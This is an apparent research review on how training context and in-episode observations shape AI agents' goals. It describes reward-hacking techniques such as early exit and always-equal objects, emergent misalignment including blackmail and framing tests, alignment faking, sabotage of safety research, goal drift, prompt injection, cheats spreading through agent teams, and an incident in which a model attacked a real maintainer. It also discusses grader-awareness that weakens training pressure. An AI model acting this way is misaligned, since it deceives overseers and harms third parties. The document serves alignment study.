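| A meaningless string | 1% | 99% | 50% |
| An instruction to hard-code | 60% | 99% | 8% |

This reproduces the main pattern, in which an instruction that describes the conduct works better than an irrelevant one, and a more persuasive instruction works better still. The model contains no motives and no beliefs about the agent itself, so the pattern alone is not evidence of either.

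But the sum describes only one kind of conduct, so it doesn't explain why learning to write insecure code would make a model praise Nazis, or why a legitimate reason for the code would prevent that. To explain both, one has to assume that the model already associates undisclosed security holes with a malicious author, probably because of the human writing it learned from. The context can then determine whether training strengthens that association or a more innocent one.

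### Rewarded hacking, with and without permission

Those models learned from recorded answers, while agents learn largely from reward. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported emergent misalignment from reinforcement learning in coding environments Anthropic uses for its own models. Their models learned about possible hacks either from hints in the system prompt, the instructions a model reads before a task, or from synthetic documents, machine-written articles and posts that a model learns to predict like ordinary web text. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) reproduced the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, using the same kinds of hack. An agent could return an object that tests as equal to anything, end the program with a success code before the tests finish, or add a settings file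 that changes how the tests run.

Outside coding, MacDiarmid's models also pretended to share their trainers' aims, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals (Jose and Stastny, 2026, *Shallow Beliefs*). When the system prompt in training permitted hacking, the models still learned to hack, but their other misconduct was 75 to 90% lower, according to Dubiński and colleagues. The tests of misconduct didn't include that permission. Anthropic has since used the method in training Claude.

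Jose and Stastny ran a similar comparison on an open-weight model, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained it with GRPO on 103 programming problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong. The system prompt described two hacks, quitting before any test ran and returning the expected outputs directly. In some runs, it added that passing the tests was the only goal and that hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case.

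They then tested the models in situations without such rewards. In one, a model acting as a trading assistant could fabricate a legal violation by a human colleague to get the firm to expand its AI trading programme. In another, it could use blackmail to stop the company from installing a system that detects misaligned models. An automated auditor added scenarios scored on eight measures, and the team averaged all ten results into one score. Across five runs, models that had learned to hack without permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Those that had learned with permission scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

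Both groups received reward for passing wrong tests by hacking, so the reward alone can't explain why they behaved differently towards a colleague. This experiment and MacDiarmid's are therefore more direct evidence about goals than any comparison of success rates. However, the groups may have differed in more than the prompt, because in reinforcement learning a model writes its own episodes. An agent that has permission to hack may reason differently before making the same hack. Training also strengthens this reasoning, so the permission could act through it.

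Other attempts have had weaker results. Golechha and colleagues trained four open models, and nearly all learned to hack, but the amount of wider misconduct varied a lot between models and tests. They also compared six system prompts on one small model, and the prompts that permitted or requested hacking led to the highest rates of blackmail and framing. The team said this comparison showed little either way, because rates were low overall and each prompt had only one training run. In a separate experiment, GPT-OSS-120B, one of those four models, and Kimi K2.5, another open model, learned to hack on a more varied set of coding tasks without hints or documents. They showed almost no wider misconduct, even when their training prompts called hacking evil while the reward still favoured it. With so little misconduct, the experiment can't show whether prompt wording prevents it, and it isn't yet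 clear when reward hacking leads to wider misconduct.

### Misconduct behind a trigger

The permitted models may also have looked better than they were, because the tests left out the text that had accompanied their training. Dubiński and colleagues examined this by adding harmless cues to the standard questions for emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model seemed well behaved without a system prompt, but gave misaligned answers when the prompt was "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The truth-seeking prompt didn't affect the original model or a copy trained on secure code.

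In another case, the training data included 90 answers about personal matters, such as a favourite composer, that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. After ordinary training, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers when the question used the same unusual format as the training examples. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" cut this to nearly zero in most runs when the test had no system prompt. Including the instruction in the test raised it to nearly 100%. In some runs, the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought out the Hitler answers.

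The invented model above gives one way this could happen. Suppose a new prompt resembles the training instruction enough to activate $c$ at half strength. Before training, the agent would hard-code about 11% of the time under that prompt. After training with the instruction, which raises $c$ from 5 to 7.1, it would do so about 74% of the time. So a fairly harmless prompt can become a trigger for hard-coding even though nobody trained the model on it.

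Other remedies left similar gaps. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes for poisonous fish dishes mixed with four times as many ordinary recipes without fish. The model then answered ordinary questions well, but gave a misaligned answer 8.7% of the time when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip. They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. When one in five examples was insecure code, the model almost never misbehaved under ordinary conditions, but it misbehaved in 22.3% of answers when told to write its answers as a Python string.

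These experiments used supervised training on recorded answers, which may make triggers stronger. When GPT-4.1 trained on deliberately wrong trivia answers it had written itself, the benign and opposite prompts no longer triggered misconduct. The exact training instruction still did, in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's wrong answers. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own output, so triggers may be weaker there, but Dubiński and colleagues didn't test this.

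Some evidence from reinforcement learning also suggests that the context of training matters. In MacDiarmid's experiment, later safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misconduct from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent.

If a trigger can still bring out the misconduct, developers could try to make the trigger unavailable. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, give the model a new word that no user can type. They teach the model the word's meaning while keeping its weights fixed, use the word in place of the English instruction during training, and delete it before release. When Qwen3.6-27B was trained on reckless sports advice with the English instruction, typing that instruction later made it misbehave in 32% of answers. When the invented word was used in training instead, typing the English instruction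 did so in 0.1%. The method failed for sycophancy (telling users that their wrong answers are right) and harassment. In two of three models, attackers who had the weights could also find prompts that brought back part of the misconduct. Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides the conduct instead of deleting it.

### Text without any reward

Inoculation needs a later training signal whose meaning the context can change. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text alone can change a model's choices. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. For some models, about 1% of the training text was synthetic stories, articles and lectures in which AI systems acted well in high-stakes situations, while for others the AI systems in these documents acted badly.

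The team then described situations to the models and offered two actions, one of which was harmful but useful to an AI with aims of its own, such as avoiding shutdown. A model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful action 45% of the time. The rate was 51% after training on the documents about bad AI behaviour, 9% after training on those about good behaviour, and 31% when most discussion of AI was removed from the training text. On questions drawn from textbooks, for which the team had written no documents, training on good behaviour still reduced the rate from 40% to 6%, while training on bad behaviour had no effect.

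When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest after identical further training, the model with the good examples still chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Oddly, the model that had read about bad AI behaviour also did better than the ordinary one after this training.

No grader scored these models' choices while they trained on the documents, so prediction training alone changed what they chose. But the question was multiple choice, and a model trained to continue text may have given the answer it predicted an AI assistant would give. The result would be more convincing if the models had acted the same way during long tasks.

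In a preliminary experiment in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed whether Claude tends to hack its rewards, without showing what a hack looks like, and measured the models' behavior. Hacking increased or decreased depending on what the documents claimed.

Golechha and colleagues found that training on documents mostly taught models facts. Before any reinforcement learning, models trained on about 70,000 documents describing three reward hacks mentioned those hacks in 25 to 30% of answers to general questions about reward hacking, against 0 to 7% for other models, but almost never used them in coding tasks unless a prompt encouraged it. After reinforcement learning, two of the four models hacked reliably without hints, presumably because reward strengthened something the documents had made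 available.

### A belief that training did not respect

If permitting reward hacking in the prompt prevents wider misconduct, training a model to believe that hacking is acceptable should too. Jose and Stastny tested this by training Llama on about 56,000 documents (200 million tokens) saying that reward hacking helps developers find and repair flaws. The model adopted this belief by every measure they used, defending hacking in debates and approving of its own hacked solutions. They then gave it the same reinforcement learning as before.

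The model that had read the documents showed worse misconduct beyond hacking. Four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, above all five runs of the hackers that had read no documents. Both groups hacked at nearly the same rate by the end, and GRPO gives no learning signal once every attempt succeeds, so neither group kept learning from hacks for long after reaching that point. The documents had already raised misconduct somewhat before the reinforcement learning, mainly in the blackmail test, but the gap between the groups remained without that test.

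Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the model's existing link between hacking and misconduct. As a check, they trained another copy of Llama on 19,000 documents saying that reward hackers tend to judge actions by their consequences, a link the model didn't already strongly make. After learning to hack, this copy gave many more consequentialist answers to ethical questions, although neither the documents nor the hacking had that effect alone. So documents could change what a rewarded action taught the model, but they didn't override an association from its original training. The experiment used one model and fairly little text compared with that training.

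Documents can work as inoculation when they introduce a new word. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents saying that AI systems behave badly for research in a "quarantine" mode and behave well outside it. They then trained the model on harmful advice, with a system prompt that placed it in this mode. Outside the mode, its rates of harmful advice and other misconduct were 21% and 17%, compared with 49% and 41% for a model without the documents. A model with the same prompts but no documents improved little, so the documents' account of the mode mattered. The method didn't beat ordinary inoculation prompting and worked unreliably for smaller and larger models, and similar prompts could still bring back misconduct.

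### Motive, self-image or rule

One explanation is that the context determines which motive accounts for the rewarded action. An agent that hacks with permission may be following instructions, while an agent that hacks without it is disregarding what the user wants. The same reward then strengthens different motives, as in the behavioral selection model. Brown and Young saw a similar effect in maze agents, whose goals from earlier training affected which feature of a rewarded object they came to value, though that earlier training also used rewards.

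Another explanation is that the agent sees itself hack, or reads that AI systems do, and concludes that it is the kind of agent that does such things. The documents about good and bad AI behaviour fit this explanation well, since they contained neither reward nor the agent's own conduct. Tan and colleagues found a small-scale version of this effect. They first taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, then trained it on capitalized Spanish answers after the prompt "You are Bob." This prompt kept the model from learning Spanish as a general habit about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish did. The same method worked less well with Alice, a character who used capitals.

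Such a self-image is a belief in form but acts much like a goal. An agent that believes it is dishonest may lie even if it doesn't want anything the lie would achieve. Under the definitions used so far, the self-image counts as a goal only if the agent's choices favour some outcome across situations.

The agent may instead have learned only a rule tied to the prompt, such as "misbehave when text like this appears". Prompts with opposite meanings can trigger the misbehaviour, which fits such a rule much better than it fits a motive of obeying instructions. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) supports a version of this explanation. Across two behaviours and two model sizes, the prompts that most strongly brought back the suppressed conduct put the model into internal states close to those it had been in during training. Similarity in wording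 or meaning predicted the effect less well. But this is a correlation, and a change in the agent's motive might produce similar internal states.

A rule triggered by the training framing doesn't explain everything either. GPT-4o trained on insecure code for students gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time, even when the test questions used the same framing as the training. GPT-4.1 reached 7.1% in the same test, so how much such a rule explains may depend on the model.

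The explanations predict different results in experiments that nobody has yet combined. If training strengthened obedience, a permitted hacker should stop as soon as a new user forbids an easy hack, whatever the system prompt, while an unpermitted hacker should carry on. If training changed the model's self-image, credibly telling the unpermitted hacker that its past hacks were an authorized exercise should improve its conduct elsewhere, even in situations unrelated to code. If training created a rule, neither correction should matter much, and restoring the internal state that the training prompt produced should be enough to bring back the misconduct. To test that last prediction, researchers would have to set the internal state directly, not just find prompts that happen to produce it.

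Jose and Stastny's result makes the self-image test harder to interpret. When asked, their model accepted that hacking was fine, yet its later conduct didn't follow from that belief. If correcting a model's stated belief left its conduct unchanged, the model might have a wrong goal or a deeper belief that the correction hadn't reached.

### How close this comes to a test report

Inoculation prompts, like ordinary observations such as test output, are part of the agent's history but not of the text it learns to produce. They can still change which lesson the agent learns from the same reward. This refutes the strongest form of the claim that unscored text affects only the agent's beliefs about the task, but it doesn't show that test output has an effect of comparable size.

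A system prompt comes from the developer, appears at the start of every episode and sets out what conduct is acceptable, whereas a test report varies from turn to turn and gives results, such as one failure in 42 tests. Some observations do judge conduct, though. Suppose a visible test requires a payment on 29 February 2100, a date that does not exist, and the agent passes it by making the function return 29 days for that month. In one repository, a file explains that the client's contracts really count leap years that way. In another, a file says that the test is wrong and will be corrected. The edit and the reward are the same in both, but the second agent has learned to exploit a mistake that somebody had pointed out. The experiments with prompts suggest that the two agents could generalize differently, but none of those experiments put the framing in tool output, and a model may pay less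 attention to a file than to its system prompt.

The documents differ from ordinary observations more in content than in volume. Llama's 200 million tokens on reward hacking are fewer than the roughly 320 million observation tokens in the recorded terminal episodes used for ActObs. But the documents repeated one claim about AI conduct from many angles, while terminal output rarely mentions AI, so learning to predict error messages gives an agent little reason to revise its view of what AI systems are like.

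The fishing trips and Python strings may be better guides, because neither contains guidance on how an assistant should behave. A surface feature of the training situation was enough to determine where misconduct appeared. Test reports and shell prompts are surface features of nearly every coding episode, so if an agent learns bad conduct there, the look of a terminal could come to trigger it. This is one possible reason MacDiarmid's models behaved well in chats after safety training but less well in agentic work.

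Reward also changes how a model represents its prompt. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* describes a penalty for changes in the model's predictions of its prompt's tokens, which leaves its answers free to change. With this penalty, hacking stayed under 3% on three sets of tasks where ordinary training led to rates of up to 100%, and the models solved the tasks properly at least as often. Apparently, the models learned to hack by learning to represent the task differently. A similar penalty on test reports might show whether an agent's goals depend on how it learns to interpret those reports.

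A test report is most likely to shape an agent's motives through what the agent writes about it. Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 models on deliberately wrong trivia answers, either with or without the reasoning that had produced them. The reasoning often gave a harmless explanation, such as that the user wanted a wrong answer. When the prompt again included the training instruction, the models trained with the reasoning misbehaved in 3.1% of answers, compared with 6.3% for those trained on the same answers without it. A coding agent also comments on a failed test before it acts. It may write that the test must reflect what the client wants, or that the test is wrong but passing it is what counts. This comment, unlike the report, is one of the agent's actions, so if the episode succeeds, training makes both the comment and the code edit more probable.

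## What an agent learns within an episode about its task and its grader

An agent's weights stay fixed during an episode, but its history keeps growing, and each action depends on all of that history. If the agent comments on a failed test, the comment influences what it does next, and training can strengthen the comment only after the episode ends. An agent can therefore finish an episode doing something quite different from what it set out to do.

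One way to picture this is to treat the agent as unsure what its task is. Let $z$ stand for one possible account of the task. Then

$$\pi_\theta(a\mid h)=\sum_z P_\theta(z\mid h)\,\pi_\theta(a\mid h,z)$$

where $P_\theta(z\mid h)$ is the weight the agent gives to that account after reading the history $h$. Suppose the agent starts out 95% sure that the client wants dates from the real calendar, and otherwise thinks that the client counts every fourth year as a leap year. It then opens a contract with a payment on 29 February 2100, which it considers ten times as likely if the client counts that way. Its odds fall from 19:1 to 1.9:1, or about 66%. After a second such contract they are 0.19:1, or 16%, and the agent will probably make the function return 29 days. A real network needn't store any such probabilities, but the sum shows how reading alone can redirect an agent.

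### A new plan, a new reading or a new aim

In the original leap-year episode, seeing the number 28 led the agent to move from schedule.py to dates.py, which was a new plan for the same goal. The contracts change the agent's interpretation of its instruction, which is a belief about what the client wants. If its goal was to satisfy the client, that goal stays the same.

Suppose that after forty turns one test still fails, and the agent deletes it. Nothing the agent read suggested that the client wanted fewer tests. The agent seems to be pursuing a clean test report for its own sake, although it may have had that goal before the episode began.

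A plain correction helps separate these cases. If the client confirms that the real calendar applies, an agent that had misread the instruction should restore the century rule. An agent that keeps deleting tests after the client objects seems more likely to have a different goal. It may instead have lost track of the objection in a long history, so the correction has to be recent and hard to miss.

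### Goal drift over long tasks

Researchers use *goal drift* to mean an agent's tendency to move away from its instructed goal during a long task. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines it more narrowly, as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall task. Its example is an agent assigned to check other agents' answers that rejects ones already meeting the task's requirements.

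Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured drift in a simulated investment firm. The system prompt told the agent either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio, and the two goals required different purchases. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received emails and news articles that promoted the other goal but contained no order to adopt it. The drift score is how much this pressure reduced the share of the budget that the agent invested according to its assigned goal. If the share was 80% without the pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2.

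With a prompt that only stated the goal, four models from 2024 had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93 when told to maximize profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when told to minimize emissions. Adding a few sentences that called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift. This suggests that much of the drift came from the models reinterpreting the instruction. An email from a pension trustee is reasonable evidence about what a firm's clients want, unless someone has told the agent to disregard it.

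In a harder version, the agent's instructions were to pursue profit first, as a means to cutting emissions, and to return to cutting emissions once the firm's assets passed a threshold. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens. The agents were worse at selling the stocks they already held than at choosing new ones.

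To find out why the agents drifted, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instruction wasn't the main cause. They then replaced the agent's earlier replies and tool use with random strings, and drift rose with the number of these examples. Apparently the agents were continuing the pattern in their own transcripts. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. Also, an agent that copied the random strings would get the maximum drift score without pursuing any goal.

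Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with models from 2025. Apart from GPT-4o mini, which they included for comparison, the models showed almost no drift over 30 quarters of pressure. They then had the newer models take over a simulation in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Several carried on in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash typically identified the right goal but did not pursue it effectively. In the version where the goal switched, most models put new money into the right stocks but kept the ones they already held.

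This looks more like a failure to act on a goal than a change of goal. Some of it was also misreading, since GPT-5-mini went from imperfect to perfect adherence when Menon and colleagues made it explicit that the budget included stocks already held. Other cases are harder to explain that way. When the team rewrote the system prompt after 15 quarters to assign the opposite goal, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old one. The effect also depends heavily on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where the task was to sort a queue of patients, most models recovered fully from a drifted transcript.

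Agents also drift more readily toward some values than others. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and a standing rule that favoured one value over another. One rule put speed above security by telling the agent to skip a repeated login check. Comments in the code argued against the rule, more insistently in some files than in others. GPT-5 mini broke this rule in none of its ten runs at the first task and in all ten by the ninth. When the rule favoured security and the comments argued for convenience or speed, it rarely broke the rule.

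The comments therefore seem to have brought out values that the models already held, though Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy when comments argued for better data. Here too, the agents may have concluded that the standing rule was out of date. The strongest comments took the form of legal notices and security reviews, and an employee who found one might sensibly conclude the same. Saebo and colleagues did not test whether the agents went back to the rule once somebody confirmed that it still applied.

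### Why a tool result can act as an instruction

A comment in a file can influence an agent as an order would because the model receives both as tokens in one sequence, along with the system prompt, the user's request and the contents of web pages. Markers show where each part begins, but they are tokens too, and the network has no separate channel for commands. The model has to learn from training how much authority to give each part. It learned to do what a text asks from examples in which the text should be followed, and this habit may extend to similar wording elsewhere.

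Current language models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text, which Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) describe in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* as a basic weakness. Attackers can exploit it by planting instructions in a page or an email, which is called prompt injection. The authors cite a study that tested 30 agents on 1,054 cases, in which planted text succeeded against an agent built on GPT-4 about a quarter of the time. Some developers train models to prioritize the system prompt over the user and the user over tool results.

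An agent that obeys planted text may still have its original goal. If it aims to do what its user wants and mistakes a stranger's sentence for the user's, it has a false belief about who is speaking. Ignoring every tool result would prevent this mistake, but then the agent couldn't learn from the contracts that the client counts leap years differently. It has to let observations change its understanding of the task while judging which ones should.

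Priority training doesn't settle that judgement. Menon and colleagues told models to pursue profit in the system prompt and to lower emissions in the user message. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini always followed the system prompt. The Gemini models usually followed the user message, but they resisted drift better than Qwen3-235B, which followed the system prompt more often than they did.

### A teammate's accepted cheat

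Some observations contain no instruction and still change what an agent does. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents from six frontier models. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task as specified. Agents in teams could also open a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one.

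Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. Among agents whose record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% did, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The effect appeared with one accepted cheat and differed between models:

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

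The first column is high for GPT-5.6 Luna partly because the team instructions explained that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 lone agents that read this explanation, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that did not read it and had an empty record. The agents apparently took a grading rule as a hint about what was acceptable.

Vaid considers two explanations, that agents treat the accepted label as permission and that they learn a method from the record. The label matters, since copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheat's author. But if the agents had been learning only what was allowed, that information should have stopped nearly all of them. The method matters too, since showing lone agents a working cheat without any author raised cheating from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. In another experiment,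 an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then read the record still cheated.

Permission and a method are not goals, and either would be useless to an agent that didn't already want its code to pass. The clearest evidence is that Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, although it had the same permission and method as the other models. Because the observations were the same, the difference between the models must have come from their training or design. So the experiments probably show agents learning what they can get away with, and how, to pursue an aim they already had. But a label could also have made passing the tests seem more important than the rule, which would be closer to a change of aim.

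A variation could help to show whether an agent takes its standards from the team or wants passing tests. The record could mark honest reports of the faulty test as accepted and cheats as rejected, while honest code still failed the tests. In the first case the agent would report the fault, and in the second it would go on cheating.

When the cheat was not labeled, one message from an honest teammate that named the faulty test and the rule cut the number of cheaters from 61 of 80 to 12, and two messages cut it to 2. After the automatic check had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated despite a warning. These agents had read the rule twice, so ignorance of it probably doesn't explain their cheating. They may have concluded that the system's acceptance overrode the rule, or they may have cared more about acceptance than about the rule.

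### Facts that did not change an attack

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, offers a clearer way to distinguish an agent's beliefs from its goals. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

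The model had described the people it was targeting as "personas", so it might have thought they were part of the exercise. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the researchers didn't yet know how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test. If a mistaken belief caused the attack, correcting that belief should have stopped it.

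Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tried this in simulated replays in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Long tasks produce more text than a model can read at once, so the agent's software periodically replaces the history with a summary. The team took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added up to 16 pieces of information, for example that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with invented tool results, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

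After about four additions, most of the model's answers described the attack as harmful and out of bounds. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. When the team also added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, the model attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

This comes close to the experiment that holds beliefs fixed and observes the choice. The model had the relevant fact and could state what followed from it, but it attacked anyway. This suggests that avoiding harm to a stranger counted for little in its choices at that point. The explicit prohibition deterred the model much more than the facts that made the attack harmful, which fits an agent that aims to finish the exercise by any means nobody has ruled out.

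Other interpretations remain. A model may state a fact when asked but not use it while working, as the agents in the small grid world did. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. The model may also have still suspected that it was in a simulation, which would have been correct in the replays. Six of the seven models Järviniemi and colleagues compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they described the attack as harmful to real people. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

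The model's reasoning suggests an influence in the other direction, with its aim shaping its belief about whether the maintainer was simulated. When Mythos 5 found a file of instructions for AI coding assistants in the project, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers who use AI assistants keep such files. The team found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that the maintainer was simulated and none that the maintainer was real. Random mistakes would presumably have favoured both conclusions.

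This qualifies Yudkowsky's claim that reality hits back at false beliefs. Nothing in the episode penalized the belief that the maintainer was invented, and the belief made it easier for the agent to continue. An agent can therefore read many observations and still become less accurate about the very facts that would hinder it. In separate incidents that Anthropic investigated, the prompt had falsely told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, so it was more natural for Claude to start out believing that.

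### Working out how the work is scored

An agent can also use its observations to learn about whoever is judging it. A coding agent can often read the tests that will decide its reward or see the results of earlier attempts. In an experiment UK AISI described in April 2026, an agent in a sealed-off environment identified AISI by name, inferred who its human operator was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research, despite precautions against this.

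Models use what they learn about their task and grader. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", meaning a model's stated reasoning about how its work will be graded or rewarded. In the replays, Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack, and Järviniemi's team thinks this may be partly because it more often suspected a test of its alignment. Good conduct that depends on recognizing a test is weak evidence of a good goal. In Højmark's earlier experiment, a version of o3 kept or broke a promise depending on what it believed its grader rewarded.

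Hubinger and colleagues also argue that an agent that knows what its trainers reward can perform well whatever its own goal is. Once it does, training puts little pressure on that goal to change, so the agent can model the objective without internalizing it.

A small invented model shows how the pressure falls. Take only the episodes where different goals would earn different rewards, and assume that the grader is right in all of them. Let $g$ be the chance that the agent acts on the intended goal. Let $s$ be the chance that, when acting on some other goal, it still does what the grader rewards because it has worked out the scoring. The average reward is

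$$J = g + (1-g)\,s$$

and the gains from raising each quantity are

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial g} = 1-s, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial s} = 1-g$$

A small increase in $g$ raises the reward by 0.8 times that increase when $s$ is 0.2, but by only 0.05 times when $s$ is 0.95. Similarly, an agent that nearly always acts on the intended goal gains little from studying its grader. Learning about either the goal or the grader first therefore weakens the pressure to learn about the other.

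Suppose training moves $g$ at a speed $\alpha(1-s)$ and $s$ at a speed $\beta(1-g)$. Then $\beta(1-g)^2-\alpha(1-s)^2$ stays constant throughout, which determines where training stops:

| Learning speeds | $s$ at the start | $g$ at the start | $g$ when the reward stops rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal twice as fast as scoring | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Scoring four times as fast as goal | 0 | 0 | 13% |
| Equal | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5% |

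The bottom row is the relevant case for long episodes. If the agent can read how its work is scored, it starts near $s = 0.9$ before training has changed any weights. All the agents in the table end with a perfect reward, so developers who watched only the reward could not tell them apart.

### When knowledge of the grader protects a goal

The argument holds only if the agent has a reason to use what it knows. Suppose a coding agent's only goal is for the visible tests to pass, and it learns that a hidden test follows the real calendar. The hidden test has no bearing on that goal, so the agent won't add the century rule. It loses reward, $s$ stays low, and training continues to put pressure on its goal despite what it has learned.

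The robot in Hubinger and colleagues' grid example had such a motive. It went to corner A, although it wanted something else, because its goal extended beyond the current episode and it expected training to stop changing that goal. An agent that wants correct programs only in this episode doesn't have this reason to protect its goal.

An agent that only wants reward in the current episode doesn't need this foresight. Once it works out what the grader rewards, the pressure towards the intended goal disappears, because its own goal already fits the reward perfectly.

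One objection to the argument is that an agent working out its grader afresh in each episode will sometimes get it wrong. Each mistake lowers its reward and restores some pressure on its goal. At $s = 0.95$ this pressure is small but never zero, and training may run for a very long time. But agents that study their graders may get better at working them out faster than the remaining pressure changes their goals.

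Another objection is that training might instil the intended goal while the agent is still too weak to think about graders. That seemed more plausible when researchers pictured agents learning from nothing. Before its first episode, a language model has already learned from text about tests, rewards and AI training. It has also learned a great deal about what people want, so the intended goal may be just as easy to learn. The model above can't show which advantage is larger.

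Low pressure on the goal also doesn't guarantee that it stays stable, although Hubinger and colleagues suggest that it might crystallize once the agent understands the objective. Training still changes the weights for other reasons, such as making the agent faster or better at reading error messages, and the same weights produce its choices. With little pressure in any direction, the goal could drift towards the intended one or away from it. An agent that wanted to prevent this would have to notice the drift and influence its own training, which is much harder than passing a test.

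Researchers could test the central claim directly by training two copies of a model on the same tasks with the same rewards and letting only one copy read the grader's code during its episodes. They would then give both copies unfamiliar tasks where the intended outcome differs from what any visible check rewards, and tell them credibly that nobody will score the result. If the copy that had read the grader's code pursued the intended outcome less, its observations would have affected its goal indirectly, by weakening the training pressure that shapes it, unlike in all the other routes.

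### What outlasts the episode

An episode leaves the agent's weights unchanged, so whatever the agent concluded from its reading is lost when the episode ends unless something carries it forward. Vaid's experiments show how quickly this can happen. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were given a new problem and an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had never seen an accepted cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not. In networks of 256 agents, one planted cheater raised cheating on the first problem to 30% within three rounds, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem. These networks tested a weaker influence, because no submission in them was labelled as accepted.

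A full transcript can preserve more than notes do, because a summary that replaces the history keeps only what its writer thought important. In experiments by Menon's team, strong models inherited drift from a weaker model's complete transcript, which contained dozens of examples of the wrong behaviour. Notes may record the conclusion but leave out the pattern of behaviour. Syed and colleagues warn that an agent's stored memory can also carry planted or mistaken text into later sessions, where an agent may be unable to tell where it came from.

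A shared record can spread a cheat even if each agent is unlikely to start one. In Vaid's teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before the record contained any work. If the four members of a team decided independently, the chance that at least one cheated would be $1-0.67^4$, or about 80%. Any cheating agent's code would then be in the record, labeled as accepted, when its teammates started the next round.

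Training makes the change more lasting. If a developer trains on such episodes and the grader uses the same faulty test, the policy gradient makes cheating more probable after a history that contains an accepted cheat. Some of that increase may extend to histories without one. The "accepted" label might limit the damage, as inoculation prompting does, by giving the agent an innocent reason for the cheat, or it might equally become a trigger that brings the cheat back. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat in a training set produces lasting misalignment, and suggests labelling code as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests.
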